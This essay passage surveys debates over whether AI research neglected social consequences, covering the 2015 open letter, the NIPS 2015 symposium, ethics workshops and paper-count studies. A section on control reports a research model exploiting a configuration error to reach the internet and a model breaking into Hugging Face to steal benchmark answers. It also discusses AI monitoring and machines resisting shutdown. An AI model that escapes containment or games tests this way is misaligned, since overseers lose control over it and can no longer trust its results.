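Russell's argument reached a wide audience through the open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in January 2015, just after holding a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, lawyers, economists and specialists in risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a Cambridge centre for the study of extreme risks, explained the thinking behind the letter in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He wrote that asking "can we build it?" was no longer enough, and that researchers also had to ask how to build it for the most benefit and how laws and economies would need to change.

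According to the news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), hundreds of people had signed the open letter by 12 January, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and others from leading universities and from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The total later passed 8,000.

AI researchers wrote the letter, although celebrities got the attention. The magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues, 2015), with ten names at the end. These included the founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as well as Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09. Any charge of neglect in the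 letter was therefore partly self-criticism, and the wording was mild. The ten wrote that the field had "focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose". They asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and did not ask anyone to stop or slow down.

The letter came with a longer list of research topics, which Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote up from suggestions made at the conference. More than half of it is about the near term. The first topics are economic: which jobs machines will take over and in what order, what happens to the wages of less skilled workers, and whether a basic income or changes to the tax system would help. Legal and ethical questions follow. If driverless cars halved the 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. Other questions are whether a ban on autonomous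 weapons could define autonomy precisely enough to be enforceable, and how the right to privacy should apply to software that interprets surveillance footage and emails. Together, these topics fill roughly a quarter of the main text.

The rest of the near-term part covers computer science under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity, which the vacuum cleaner example illustrates, means checking that the requirements were the right ones. Security is protection against outside manipulation, and control is people's ability to correct a system once it is running. The long-term part uses the same four headings for much more capable machines. Under control, for instance, it covers how to design a system that will not try to avoid being switched off.

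"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified the long-term research without claiming that such machines were likely. It noted that researchers disagreed about the chance, but that few would say with great confidence that it was negligible. In 1933, it pointed out, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The paper compared a modest research budget to home insurance, which makes sense even though most houses never burn down. The Rutherford story shows only that a confident expert can be wrong, and experts have also been wrong in predicting that machines would soon think. The insurance argument is better, but it justifies only modest spending. It doesn't establish how much of the field's effort should go to control, or whether early work on unknown machines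 would be useful.

Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", a label its authors strongly rejected. It seems fairer to criticize it for not mentioning biased risk scores in courts or unfair decisions about loans and hiring. Crawford and Calo wrote about these systems, among others, the following year. The agenda does cover jobs, cars, weapons and privacy, and it warns that the inequality caused by automation may follow lines of race, class and gender. Calo must have known about the agenda, since its authors thanked him for his comments and cited his proposal for a federal robotics commission.

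### The argument at NIPS, December 2015

Many researchers remained unconvinced. In December 2015 the NIPS conference held a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us" on the social impact of machine learning. Conn (2015) described the discussion in *The AI Wars*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which had a stake in the outcome.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, and Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, considered human-level AI too distant to be worth their time. Both mentioned the possibility of another "AI winter", a long period in which research stalls. Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. LeCun did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant, and argued that machines would lack the drives that make people harm one another. He saw no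 reason to build a self-preservation instinct into them.

Legg replied that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". Both can be true if newspapers exaggerate the danger while laboratories pay it too little attention. He said that if a change of this size was coming, it would be responsible to start thinking about its technical, social and legal aspects in advance. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, added that people needed to prepare for better AI as well as human-level AI, because security and risk problems had already appeared.

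LeCun's point about instincts misses Russell's argument that a machine with a goal and the ability to plan will try to preserve itself, even if nobody builds that in. A stronger objection would have been to ask why future machines should be planners with fixed goals. The programs that had made deep learning famous labelled photographs, and programs of that kind don't make plans that switching them off could interrupt.

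Another panellist, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, pointed out that for now people could reprogram a system whose results they disliked or did not understand. This is a good answer for the first two vacuum cleaners. For the third, Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that "just switch it off" is like telling someone to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by putting stones on the right squares. The advice is correct, but a better player will anticipate the moves. His reply assumes a machine that is already more capable than its operators, so it is a weak argument about systems that improve gradually and fail in small ways first. The panellists agreed that AI would advance in steps, which left a lot of room for dispute about how early to start preparing.

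Conn concluded that the participants disagreed more about when to work on safety than about whether to do so. Ng was "glad there are other parts of society studying ethical parts of AI", but did not want to spend his own time on it. This may be the day's most revealing remark for the blind-spot claim, because Ng, a leading researcher, knew about the ethical questions and approved of the research but regarded it as other people's work. He was still concerned about social effects. He called unemployment the biggest challenge and disagreed with LeCun, who thought that economies would adapt as they had after the steam engine.

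### How the two accusations differ

Both sets of critics said the field was good at making systems work but poor at considering the consequences. Russell thought it neglected the machine's objective and people's ability to correct it. Crawford and Calo were more concerned with the institutions that used the machine. In Chicago, for example, police officers searched a list of likely victims for suspects, and a better objective for the model would not have stopped them.

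Their other examples fit Russell's account quite well. The pneumonia program learned which patients had died under the hospitals' usual care, but doctors needed to know which patients would be in danger without that care. A court's risk score trained on arrest records uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. In each case, the program could score well on the measure it was trained on and still do harm.

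The critics also had different victims in mind. Crawford and Calo worried that harm would fall mainly on people who were already disadvantaged, so they asked who gained from a system and who was harmed by it. A machine beyond human control would endanger everybody, including its owners, so Russell wrote about the values of the human race as a whole. But people want different things. If a judge and a defendant disagree about which errors a risk score should avoid, there is no single purpose to put into the machine. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models only one person giving the machine its goal and leaves the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work.

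The critics therefore called on different experts. Crawford and Calo wanted social scientists, lawyers and philosophers involved at every stage. Russell and colleagues called for lawyers, economists and ethicists, but mostly for the near-term questions. For the long-term questions, they relied on logic, probability, decision theory and computer security. AI researchers could do much of that work within computer science, which probably made this version of the complaint easier for the field to accept.

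### Control becomes routine work

Money for this research arrived quickly. Conn reports that in 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, and that backers promised $1 billion to OpenAI, a new laboratory meant to work on safety as well as capability. The 2015 list also influenced later research plans. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long agenda on preventing human extinction, presents many of its projects as ways to pursue the 2015 priorities.

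By late 2026, controlling capable systems was routine work at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company contains models during research, tests them before its employees use them, and monitors them after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company did not claim that its isolated test environments were impossible to breach.

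An earlier incident more closely resembles the vacuum cleaner example. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark test. The test was supposed to measure ability, but stealing the answers also produces a high score, and a weaker model could not have broken in. The incident is good evidence for Russell's first step but much weaker evidence for the second, since a model can steal answers without trying to preserve itself or gather resources for later.

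The accusation that nobody studies control is out of date for such companies and for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. But these organisations employ only some of the world's AI researchers, and they have not solved the problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use, as a goal. The company acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

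AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) states more bluntly that "alignment is not solved". Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, so they often use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

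## The case that the field was already paying attention

Many AI researchers thought neither accusation described their field. They could point to decades of books, panels, workshops and open letters about the social consequences of AI. They could also argue that researchers who did not address the subject often had good reason not to.

### From Weizenbaum to Asilomar

In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In the book he argued that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as judge or therapist, however capable the computers became. He also suspected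 that programs that understood speech would mainly help governments listen in on telephone calls.

Weizenbaum had asked whether a system should exist at all, a question that Crawford and Calo later complained "values in design" work rarely addresses. But his book proves only that somebody warned the field. John McCarthy, who named the field, reviewed it under the title "An Unreasonable Book".

The AAAI panel of 2008–09 is better evidence, because the field's main scientific society set it up. Eric Horvitz, then the society's president, asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider where their work might cause trouble. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarises their discussions. One subgroup examined the fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Its members were sceptical, and wanted to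 reassure the public and turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", close to what Crawford and Calo demanded seven years later. A second subgroup discussed privacy, programs that can explain their reasoning, and malware that might learn about its victims. The third discussed legal liability, machines that advise on medical treatment or the targeting of weapons, and machines that feign emotion.

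The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their experiments, but the AI researchers felt no such urgency, and some found their field's progress disappointingly slow. The findings had an hour on the IJCAI (2009) conference programme that July. The panel shows that prominent researchers had thought about social consequences, but its members were all computer scientists, and the summary does not discuss discrimination.

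### Research on discrimination

There was also a small literature on discrimination in data mining. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, of the University of Pisa, presented a way to look for discrimination in the rules that a data-mining program extracts from past decisions. Suppose a bank refused 20% of all loan applicants in a city, but 50% of the applicants there who belonged to an ethnic minority. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 2.5, and an analyst or a legislator can decide how high the ratio may go before the rule counts as discriminatory. They also showed that deleting ethnicity from the data may not prevent discrimination. If most people in one postcode belong to the minority, a program can use the postcode to refuse mostly the same applicants.

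*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes fairness research as a niche with a "trickle of papers" each year until an "unprecedented explosion" of academic interest in the two years before October 2018. So the subject existed well before the *Nature* article, but it became a major part of machine learning only afterwards.

The fairness workshop that Crawford and Calo praised began when there was still little work on the subject. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the first one, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), at NIPS in December 2014. Barocas also co-wrote the law review article that Crawford and Calo cited on disadvantaged groups. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who was writing a book on the subject, described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe.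 She wrote that as far as she knew, nobody else was paying attention to these questions when she took them up in 2011.

Several talks dealt with deployed systems. Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in sex, and found that Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. As in Sweeney's study, they could not tell whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. O'Neil added that Google changes its system constantly, so the same experiment might give a different result an hour later. Sorelle Friedler presented a way to remove the effects of past prejudice from a selection program by ranking people only against others in their own group. Josh Kroll and Ed Felten, who would announce the White House workshops in 2016, spoke about encrypted records that could prove an organisation had applied the same program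 to everyone. These records would show whether a court had bent its rules for some defendants, but not whether the rules were fair.

The strongest evidence in the field's defence is a NeurIPS workshop, since it took place at a flagship conference and covered the harms that Crawford and Calo cared about. The organisers' announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, mentions "growing anxieties" about machine learning. It presents the workshop partly as an answer to a White House review of big data, which had asked for more technical expertise to stop discrimination.

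### Joining the public debate

At the banquet after the same conference, Neil Lawrence, who had co-chaired its selection of papers, discussed another kind of pressure with a few colleagues. Musk's remark about summoning a demon seemed ridiculous to the people behind the recent advances, whose programs were only beginning to recognise speech and objects. The group disagreed about which issues mattered most. Lawrence was concerned about privacy and the use of personal data, which he later wrote about for the *Guardian*. But everyone agreed that researchers should join the debate, because otherwise somebody else would speak for them.

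The committee for NIPS 2015 then revived an old format, the symposium, to make room for large topics that might otherwise dominate the conference. One of the three symposia it chose was "Algorithms Among Us", where LeCun, Ng and Legg argued about human-level AI. Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan had proposed it. The announcement, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), set aside six hours for the effects of machine learning, particularly on privacy, military robotics, employment and liability. It urged researchers to take part in public discussion "so as not to become the victim of it", as it said genetic engineering had. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the evening, according to Conn (2015), in *NIPS Symposium 2015*. An organisation known for its fears about superintelligence therefore helped bring privacy and employment to the attention of machine-learning researchers. This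 is weak evidence against the diversion claim, because it comes from a single event.

AAAI's conference in January 2015, which accepted 539 papers, had already included events on AI and society. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Morris, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) lists a first workshop on AI and ethics, a tutorial on technological unemployment, invited talks on the future of work and on data science for social good, and a debate on autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who organised the debate, wrote in The Conversation that it was important to start discussing such things now, although he thought AI that could threaten society's future was probably still some way off.

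A speaker at the ethics workshop described it in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*. Nearly all the talks about moral dilemmas used the trolley problem, which Crawford and Calo later called too narrow. One variation was about whether a computer advising the person at the lever might lie about who was tied to the track. Michael and Susan Anderson chose a more realistic case, a machine that notices a patient has not been taking medicine and must decide when to tell a health professional. Crawford and Calo used almost the same machine as an example, the pill-checking app AiCure. The Andersons wanted to teach the machine to make the right decision, and a researcher could work on that for years without considering Crawford and Calo's question of how being watched affects a patient's relationship with the doctor.

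More workshops followed in 2016. Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) announced one at AAAI in February, whose topics included AI as a threat to humanity or its saviour. University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* gives the programme for another at IJCAI in July, which included talks on the law, automated financial trading, and robots whose workings people can understand.

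*Nature* itself had printed four short comments by researchers in May 2015, under the title "Ethics of artificial intelligence". Stuart Russell wrote that the field had to decide whether to support or oppose lethal autonomous weapons, and that doing nothing amounted to supporting their development. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, worried that colleagues tired of exaggerated headlines had stopped talking to the public. She wanted researchers to learn to explain their work and to spend a small share of their budgets on doing so. Russ Altman of Stanford, who worked on computing in medicine, feared that only well-off patients would benefit from AI and that doctors would be unable to understand or explain its recommendations. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon was the most optimistic. She argued that people and robots could make up for each other's limitations, and described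 robots that asked people for help with tasks they could not do alone.

Altman's comment, published in the same journal 17 months earlier, comes closest to Crawford and Calo's. But he worried mostly about patients who would miss out on a good system, while they worried more about people a bad system would misjudge.

### The letter on autonomous weapons

In July 2015, Russell and Walsh presented an open letter at IJCAI in Buenos Aires about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), argues that such weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power develops them, they will become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that Walsh hoped the letter would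 help talks at the United Nations.

According to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by 29 July. The number later reached 2,981, more than the total attendance of NIPS 2014. No other item in the record involves so many researchers. But signing took a minute and committed them to little, since the letter called for government action and didn't require them to change their own research. It also didn't address the use of AI in courts, banks or hospitals.

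### Stanford's hundred-year study

Horvitz wanted the AAAI panel's work to continue, and Stanford University agreed to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The project started in December 2014, with a report planned about every five years for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo setting out the project's aims, lists 18 topics, including privacy, warfare, the manipulation of voters and the philosophy of mind. Discrimination against racial or other groups is missing, as it was in 2009.

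AI100's first report came out on 1 September 2016, six weeks before Crawford and Calo's *Nature* article. Its policy chapter, later reissued as *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* (2021), warns that AI could deepen existing biases, and gives the example of speech recognition that works badly for women and for people with accents. Like Crawford and Calo's article, it says that AI might also make lending and sentencing fairer. It recommends removing the legal obstacles to outside testing that the AI Now report also complained of, and describes society as "underinvesting" in research on the social effects of AI.

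Seventeen experts, including Ryan Calo, wrote the report, and most of them worked in AI. It is the most thorough work the defence can cite, yet the experts agreed with the critics that there was too little research. They blamed society as a whole and did not single out their own field.

AI100's organisers had expected several years to prepare, but they hurried because public interest in AI grew so fast. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, recall that the panel drafted its sections in one intensive day at the 2016 AAAI conference. They admit that the panel drew on fewer disciplines and regions than they wanted. Its theme, North American cities, excluded military uses. AI100's third report appeared in November 2026, and its authors thought that the public had had little say, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100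 report*.

### How much attention this was

The record shows that AI researchers paid some attention to ethics, and Crawford and Calo did not claim otherwise. They called the fairness workshop a promising sign and asked for much more money for such work, so their dispute with the defenders was largely about quantity.

The record is weak on quantity. Most of it consists of workshops, panels, letters and invited talks outside the main conference programmes. A conference can allow a workshop with fairly little effort, and the workshop's organisers can choose their own subject. But a young researcher who spent a year on fairness for a one-day workshop got much less credit than one who spent it on a paper for the main programme. The workshops are therefore evidence that the conferences tolerated this work, but little evidence of how much they valued it.

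The same people also took part in many of these efforts. Horvitz and Selman ran the 2009 panel and helped write the open letter of January 2015, and Horvitz founded AI100. Tom Dietterich presented the panel's findings at IJCAI, co-wrote the open letter and moderated the weapons debate. David Parkes and Milind Tambe also presented the panel's findings, and later co-wrote the AI100 report. Walsh organised the debate, announced the weapons letter and spoke at the 2016 ethics workshop. Their seniority and influence strengthen the case that the field was paying attention. But half a dozen energetic organisers can produce a long list of events, and answering a charge against a whole community requires evidence about its other members, which only the weapons letter comes close to providing.

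Outside pressure also explains some of the activity. FAT/ML responded to a White House review, and Lawrence's colleagues were reacting to Musk. In undated slides called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that at the time of the 2009 panel, warnings about the risks came from outside AI and the researchers found them alarmist. The pressure does not make the response insincere, and few professions examine themselves unprompted. Pressure does, however, affect which subjects get attention. Killer robots and mass unemployment made headlines in 2015, and both were on the agenda at AAAI and NIPS. Biased risk scores did not become widely known until ProPublica's investigation in May 2016. The Pisa group's research is an exception because it came six years before the alarm over superintelligence.

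### Uses that nobody can foresee

Many AI researchers took no part in any of this, and the rest of the defence is that they did not have to. One argument is that they cannot know what their work will lead to. Someone who finds a faster way to train neural networks does not know which products will use it. AI researchers have also been poor at predicting progress in AI itself. Selman points out that many had abandoned neural networks before the networks began to work. He thought the field could agree on banning lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, because driverless cars also need autonomous systems. He did not offer this as an excuse, and recommended building safeguards into AI systems.

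Holding back also does harm. Horvitz argued that hospitals' slow adoption of machine learning was already causing unnecessary deaths, and that such delays would probably continue to do more harm than the uses people worried about. If the harms of research are speculative and the benefits are near, researchers may do the most good by continuing their work.

Researchers can often foresee the kind of harm a technology might cause even when they cannot foresee the product. The same memo included the question of whether a program that sounds human on the telephone should have to disclose that it is a machine. Four years later Google demonstrated Duplex, which booked a haircut by telephone without saying it was a machine. After complaints, the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. Researchers could also foresee that a program trained on past decisions might repeat past prejudice,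 since the Pisa group had published on the problem in 2008. Delay can also protect patients, which is why the pneumonia researchers held back their neural networks.

The difficulty of predicting social effects is a good excuse for a paper that proves a theorem about optimization, but a poor one for a paper on predicting who will commit a crime, because the intended use is obvious from the title. When a system's effects on people can't be predicted, someone has to monitor them after its release.

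### Leaving it to other experts

At "Algorithms Among Us", Andrew Ng said he was glad other parts of society were studying the ethics of AI, which implies a division of labour. An expert in neural networks has no training in interviewing police officers or in discrimination law, and may do both badly. The ethics workshop's focus on the trolley problem suggests how narrow the subject can become when technical researchers handle it. Criminologists, by contrast, found out what Chicago's list was really for. Crawford and Calo seem to support this argument when they ask other disciplines for help.

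Collaboration between disciplines works only if the other experts are there. At the fairness workshop, Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher who had moved away from traditional work in the field, suggested pairing social scientists with machine-learning specialists. She published the talk as *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* (Wallach, 2014). O'Neil liked the idea but objected on mathbabe that, while Microsoft and Bell Labs had a history of employing social scientists, finance did not and showed no sign of starting. Nobody could count on a social scientist being available when an important model was about to go into use. Even the Stanford-backed AI100 did not assemble the mix of disciplines it wanted in the time it had.

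Outside experts also need help from the people who build the systems. A sociologist cannot tell from the outside what a neural network has learned, and catching the asthma rule required both a readable model and knowledge of hospitals. A sensible division of labour would leave Ng free to work on neural networks, but some of the people building the systems would have to open them to outside experts and change them when those experts found a fault.

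### The responsibility of those who deploy

The last argument is that a hospital, court or company that uses a system should answer for it, because it chooses where to use the system, can test it there, and can switch it off. American regulation already works mostly this way, with the Food and Drug Administration covering medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration covering drones. AI100 gives a practical reason. Developers often assemble software from several suppliers' general-purpose components, and holding every supplier to the standards of the most dangerous use would be neither feasible nor desirable.

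But the AI100 report says it would be equally unwise to let unregulated components into systems on which people's safety depends. It also warns that officials without enough training may believe what technologists in industry tell them. A court that buys a risk score has a similar problem, because it can hardly judge the product without technical advice. Developers and deployers can also share responsibility. Even if the deployer has most of it, the developer of a speech recogniser may still owe customers a warning that it works badly for people with accents. In 2016 the developer and the deployer were often the same company.

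The weapons letter is hard to reconcile with a strict version of this argument. Armies deploy weapons, and few of the 2,981 researchers who signed the letter would ever have commanded one. Yet the letter compares AI researchers to the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, which makes sense only if the people who develop a technology have some responsibility for its use. A defender could reply that an autonomous weapon exists to kill, whereas a court buys a risk score in the hope of making better decisions. That difference may well justify banning one and not the other, but it does not explain why the developers of a risk score should have no duty to check whose risk it misjudges.

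## What counts of published papers show

The workshops, panels and open letters of 2009 to 2016 don't show how much of the field's ordinary research dealt with social consequences. Three teams have since tried to measure this by counting papers. Their results range from under 1% to about a third, mostly because they counted different things.

### Ethics words in titles

The simplest method is a word search. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) searched 110,108 paper titles for 28 words connected with ethics, including "moral", "privacy", "accountability", "racist", "unemployment" and "law". The papers came from conferences and journals in AI, robotics and general computing between 1981 and 2017. The researchers dropped some words that produced too many irrelevant results, such as "control", which is usually an engineering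 term in robotics, and "social", which usually came before "networks". They then checked the matches by hand and removed those unrelated to ethics.

They covered four of the flagship conferences, leaving out ICLR. The table gives the number of matches in selected years.

| Conference | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| IJCAI | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
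| NIPS | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ICML | 0 | no data | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 23 |

In 2016, the year of the *Nature* article, ethics words appeared 18 times in paper titles at these four conferences. Coakley and colleagues counted 2,214 papers accepted there that year, so fewer than one title in a hundred matched. Over the whole period there were 118 matches in 24,979 papers, only 16 of them at NIPS. Two big robotics conferences, which supplied more than half of the conference papers in the collection, had one match each in 2016.

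The number of matches grew over time, but so did the number of papers. At AAAI, matches rose from 6 in 2011 to 12 in 2016, while the rate fell from 1.9 to 1.7 per hundred papers.

These figures are also relevant to the diversion claim. Ethics words were already rare at the flagship conferences before the alarm about superintelligence, so the alarm cannot have started the neglect, though it might have prolonged it.

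### What the word list missed and what it let in

The list lacks "fairness", "discrimination", "safety" and "transparency", and it includes "bias" only in the phrase "machine bias". Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and the paper about the asthma patients, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, contain none of the 28 words. Even "There is a blind spot in AI research" would have scored zero. These omissions probably matter most for 2016 and 2017, when technical research on fairness was growing quickly, so some of the apparent lack of progress may be due to them.

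Other words could also inflate the count. "Law" appears in "power law", a statistical pattern, and "control law", a rule for steering a machine. "Secure" and "security" can refer to any work on computer security, and "fooling" could describe images that trick a neural network. The check by hand should have caught the clearest mistakes, but Prates and colleagues give no rule for deciding what counts as related to ethics and no measure of how often two people would agree.

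The results for one group of journals look wrong. The team combined eight journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), on subjects such as neural networks, fuzzy systems and speech processing, and reported 33 matches for 1992, or 32 per hundred papers. It is very hard to believe that a third of engineering papers on these subjects were about ethics that year. The rate also conflicts with the paper's text, which gives 8 per hundred as the highest rate at computing journals. Between 1990 and 2017 the group had 1,404 matches, about twelve times the total for the four flagship conferences.

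Phrases like "control law" may have been counted by mistake, as may notices naming the engineering "society" behind each journal. The check by hand seems to have failed for this group, which raises some doubt about how well it worked elsewhere. That doubt does little to help the field's defenders, because removing false matches from the flagship conferences would lower a count that is already small.

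A paper can also discuss ethics without mentioning it in the title. Where abstracts were available, Prates and colleagues measured how often a word in the abstract also appeared in the title. This happened 11.53% of the time for ethics words and 8.71% for ordinary AI terms such as "planning". They concluded that searching titles does not undercount ethics more than other subjects. That is fair, but title searches still miss nearly nine out of ten uses of ethics words in abstracts. Oddly, when the researchers searched the abstracts of AAAI and NIPS papers directly, they found ethics words about as rarely as in titles, even though the 11.53% figure implies they should have found several times as many.

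These problems make the exact figure of 18 unreliable, but the share of relevant papers would be low even if the count were far off. If the search missed four out of every five relevant papers in 2016, the true number would have been about 90, or 4% of the total. Prates and colleagues knew about the workshops but thought they were not enough. They suggested that the leading conferences add a separate ethics track alongside the technical papers.

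### A hundred papers read line by line

Researchers can find papers about ethics by searching titles, but a person has to read an ordinary technical paper to tell whether its author considered what the method might do to people.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers, with backgrounds ranging from robotics to philosophy, spent more than a year analyzing the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, over 3,500 sentences in all.

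The team rated every paper on a four-step scale for how well it connected the research to a need of society, and again for how far it discussed possible harm. They also labelled each sentence with the qualities it presented as desirable, such as speed or novelty. The list of labels started with seven ethical principles and user rights, and it grew to 75 because the team added a label whenever a sentence expressed a quality not yet on the list.

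| Rating | Link to a societal need | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 68% | 98% |
| Mentioned only | 17% | 1% |
| Some justification or discussion | 11% | 1% |
| Rigorous justification, or a deeper understanding of the harm | 4% | 0% |

Of the 100 papers, 15 offered some justification for a link to a societal need, and only two mentioned possible harm. Ninety-six appealed to performance, which usually meant greater accuracy or a better score than earlier methods. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

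Researchers can value performance without neglecting ethics. Patients benefit from accurate predictions, and Caruana and colleagues reported their readable model's accuracy in the same paper that exposed the asthma rule. Birhane and colleagues object more to how researchers measure performance than to their interest in it. The usual measure averages all predictions with equal weight, so a system can score well while failing a small group of people. They also found that 84% of the papers valued efficiency, mostly as a way to train on even more data. Few of those papers valued working with limited resources.

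They argue from such details that the field's values concentrate power among those who already have it. That is an interpretation, and a reader can accept the counts without accepting it.

### How far the readers agreed

Judgements like these are partly subjective, so two people rated each paper in a subset of 40. The pairs agreed on 87.0% of the labels for individual sentences, but this figure makes their agreement look stronger than it is. Most of the 75 labels do not apply to any given sentence, so two raters who leave nearly all of them blank will mostly agree even if they differ on which labels apply.

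A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The measure of agreement between readers is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Birhane and colleagues report a version of it at 0.45, which they call moderate, for the qualities valued in each paper. It was 0.60 for the link to a societal need and 0.79 for possible harm.

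The 0.79 figure is based on little variation, because the final ratings put 98 of the 100 papers in the same category. But the finding that only two papers mention a possible harm is easy to check, because the team has published all its annotations and readers can look for such mentions in the other 98.

The 68% figure is less certain because it depends on what counts as a need of society. Some papers cited aims such as catering to more languages or "understanding the world", which a stricter reader might not count. The readers tried to be generous, giving the top rating to any discussion as detailed as a paper's usual treatment of its technical implications, whether or not it convinced them.

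### Are highly cited papers a fair sample?

Choosing papers by citations favours general methods, the kind of work where leaving out social impact is easiest to justify. Anyone who trains neural networks can cite a paper that speeds up training, but a paper on the errors of one court's risk score has a much smaller audience. One paper in the sample gives fast algorithms for projecting a vector onto a geometric shape, and it is hard to identify who might be harmed by them.

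NeurIPS now partly accepts this excuse. In its checklist for authors, which *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) reproduces, it expects many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications", but it also asks authors to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use.

Some of the 100 papers had such a path, including work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video. None of these papers mentioned surveillance or faked videos. The objection explains much of the 68% but not these cases.

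Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because such papers show newcomers what the community rewards. They do not claim that 68% of all machine-learning papers ignore society, and their sample cannot support that claim. In an appendix, they report mistakenly including one paper that came out in 2010 and another that NeurIPS had listed but that was retracted before publication. With 100 papers in the sample, these two errors can change any percentage by at most two points. The sample ends before 2020, when NeurIPS first required authors to discuss social consequences.

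A much larger study supports the finding about performance. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, with no preference for highly cited papers. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, novelty and general usefulness. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the period, which the team took to mean that authors were stating their values more clearly, but they do not say whether ethics was among the seven. They also warn against using abstracts to judge whole papers, and a discussion of harm is more likely to appear at the end of a paper than in its abstract.

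### Teaching a program to spot social concerns

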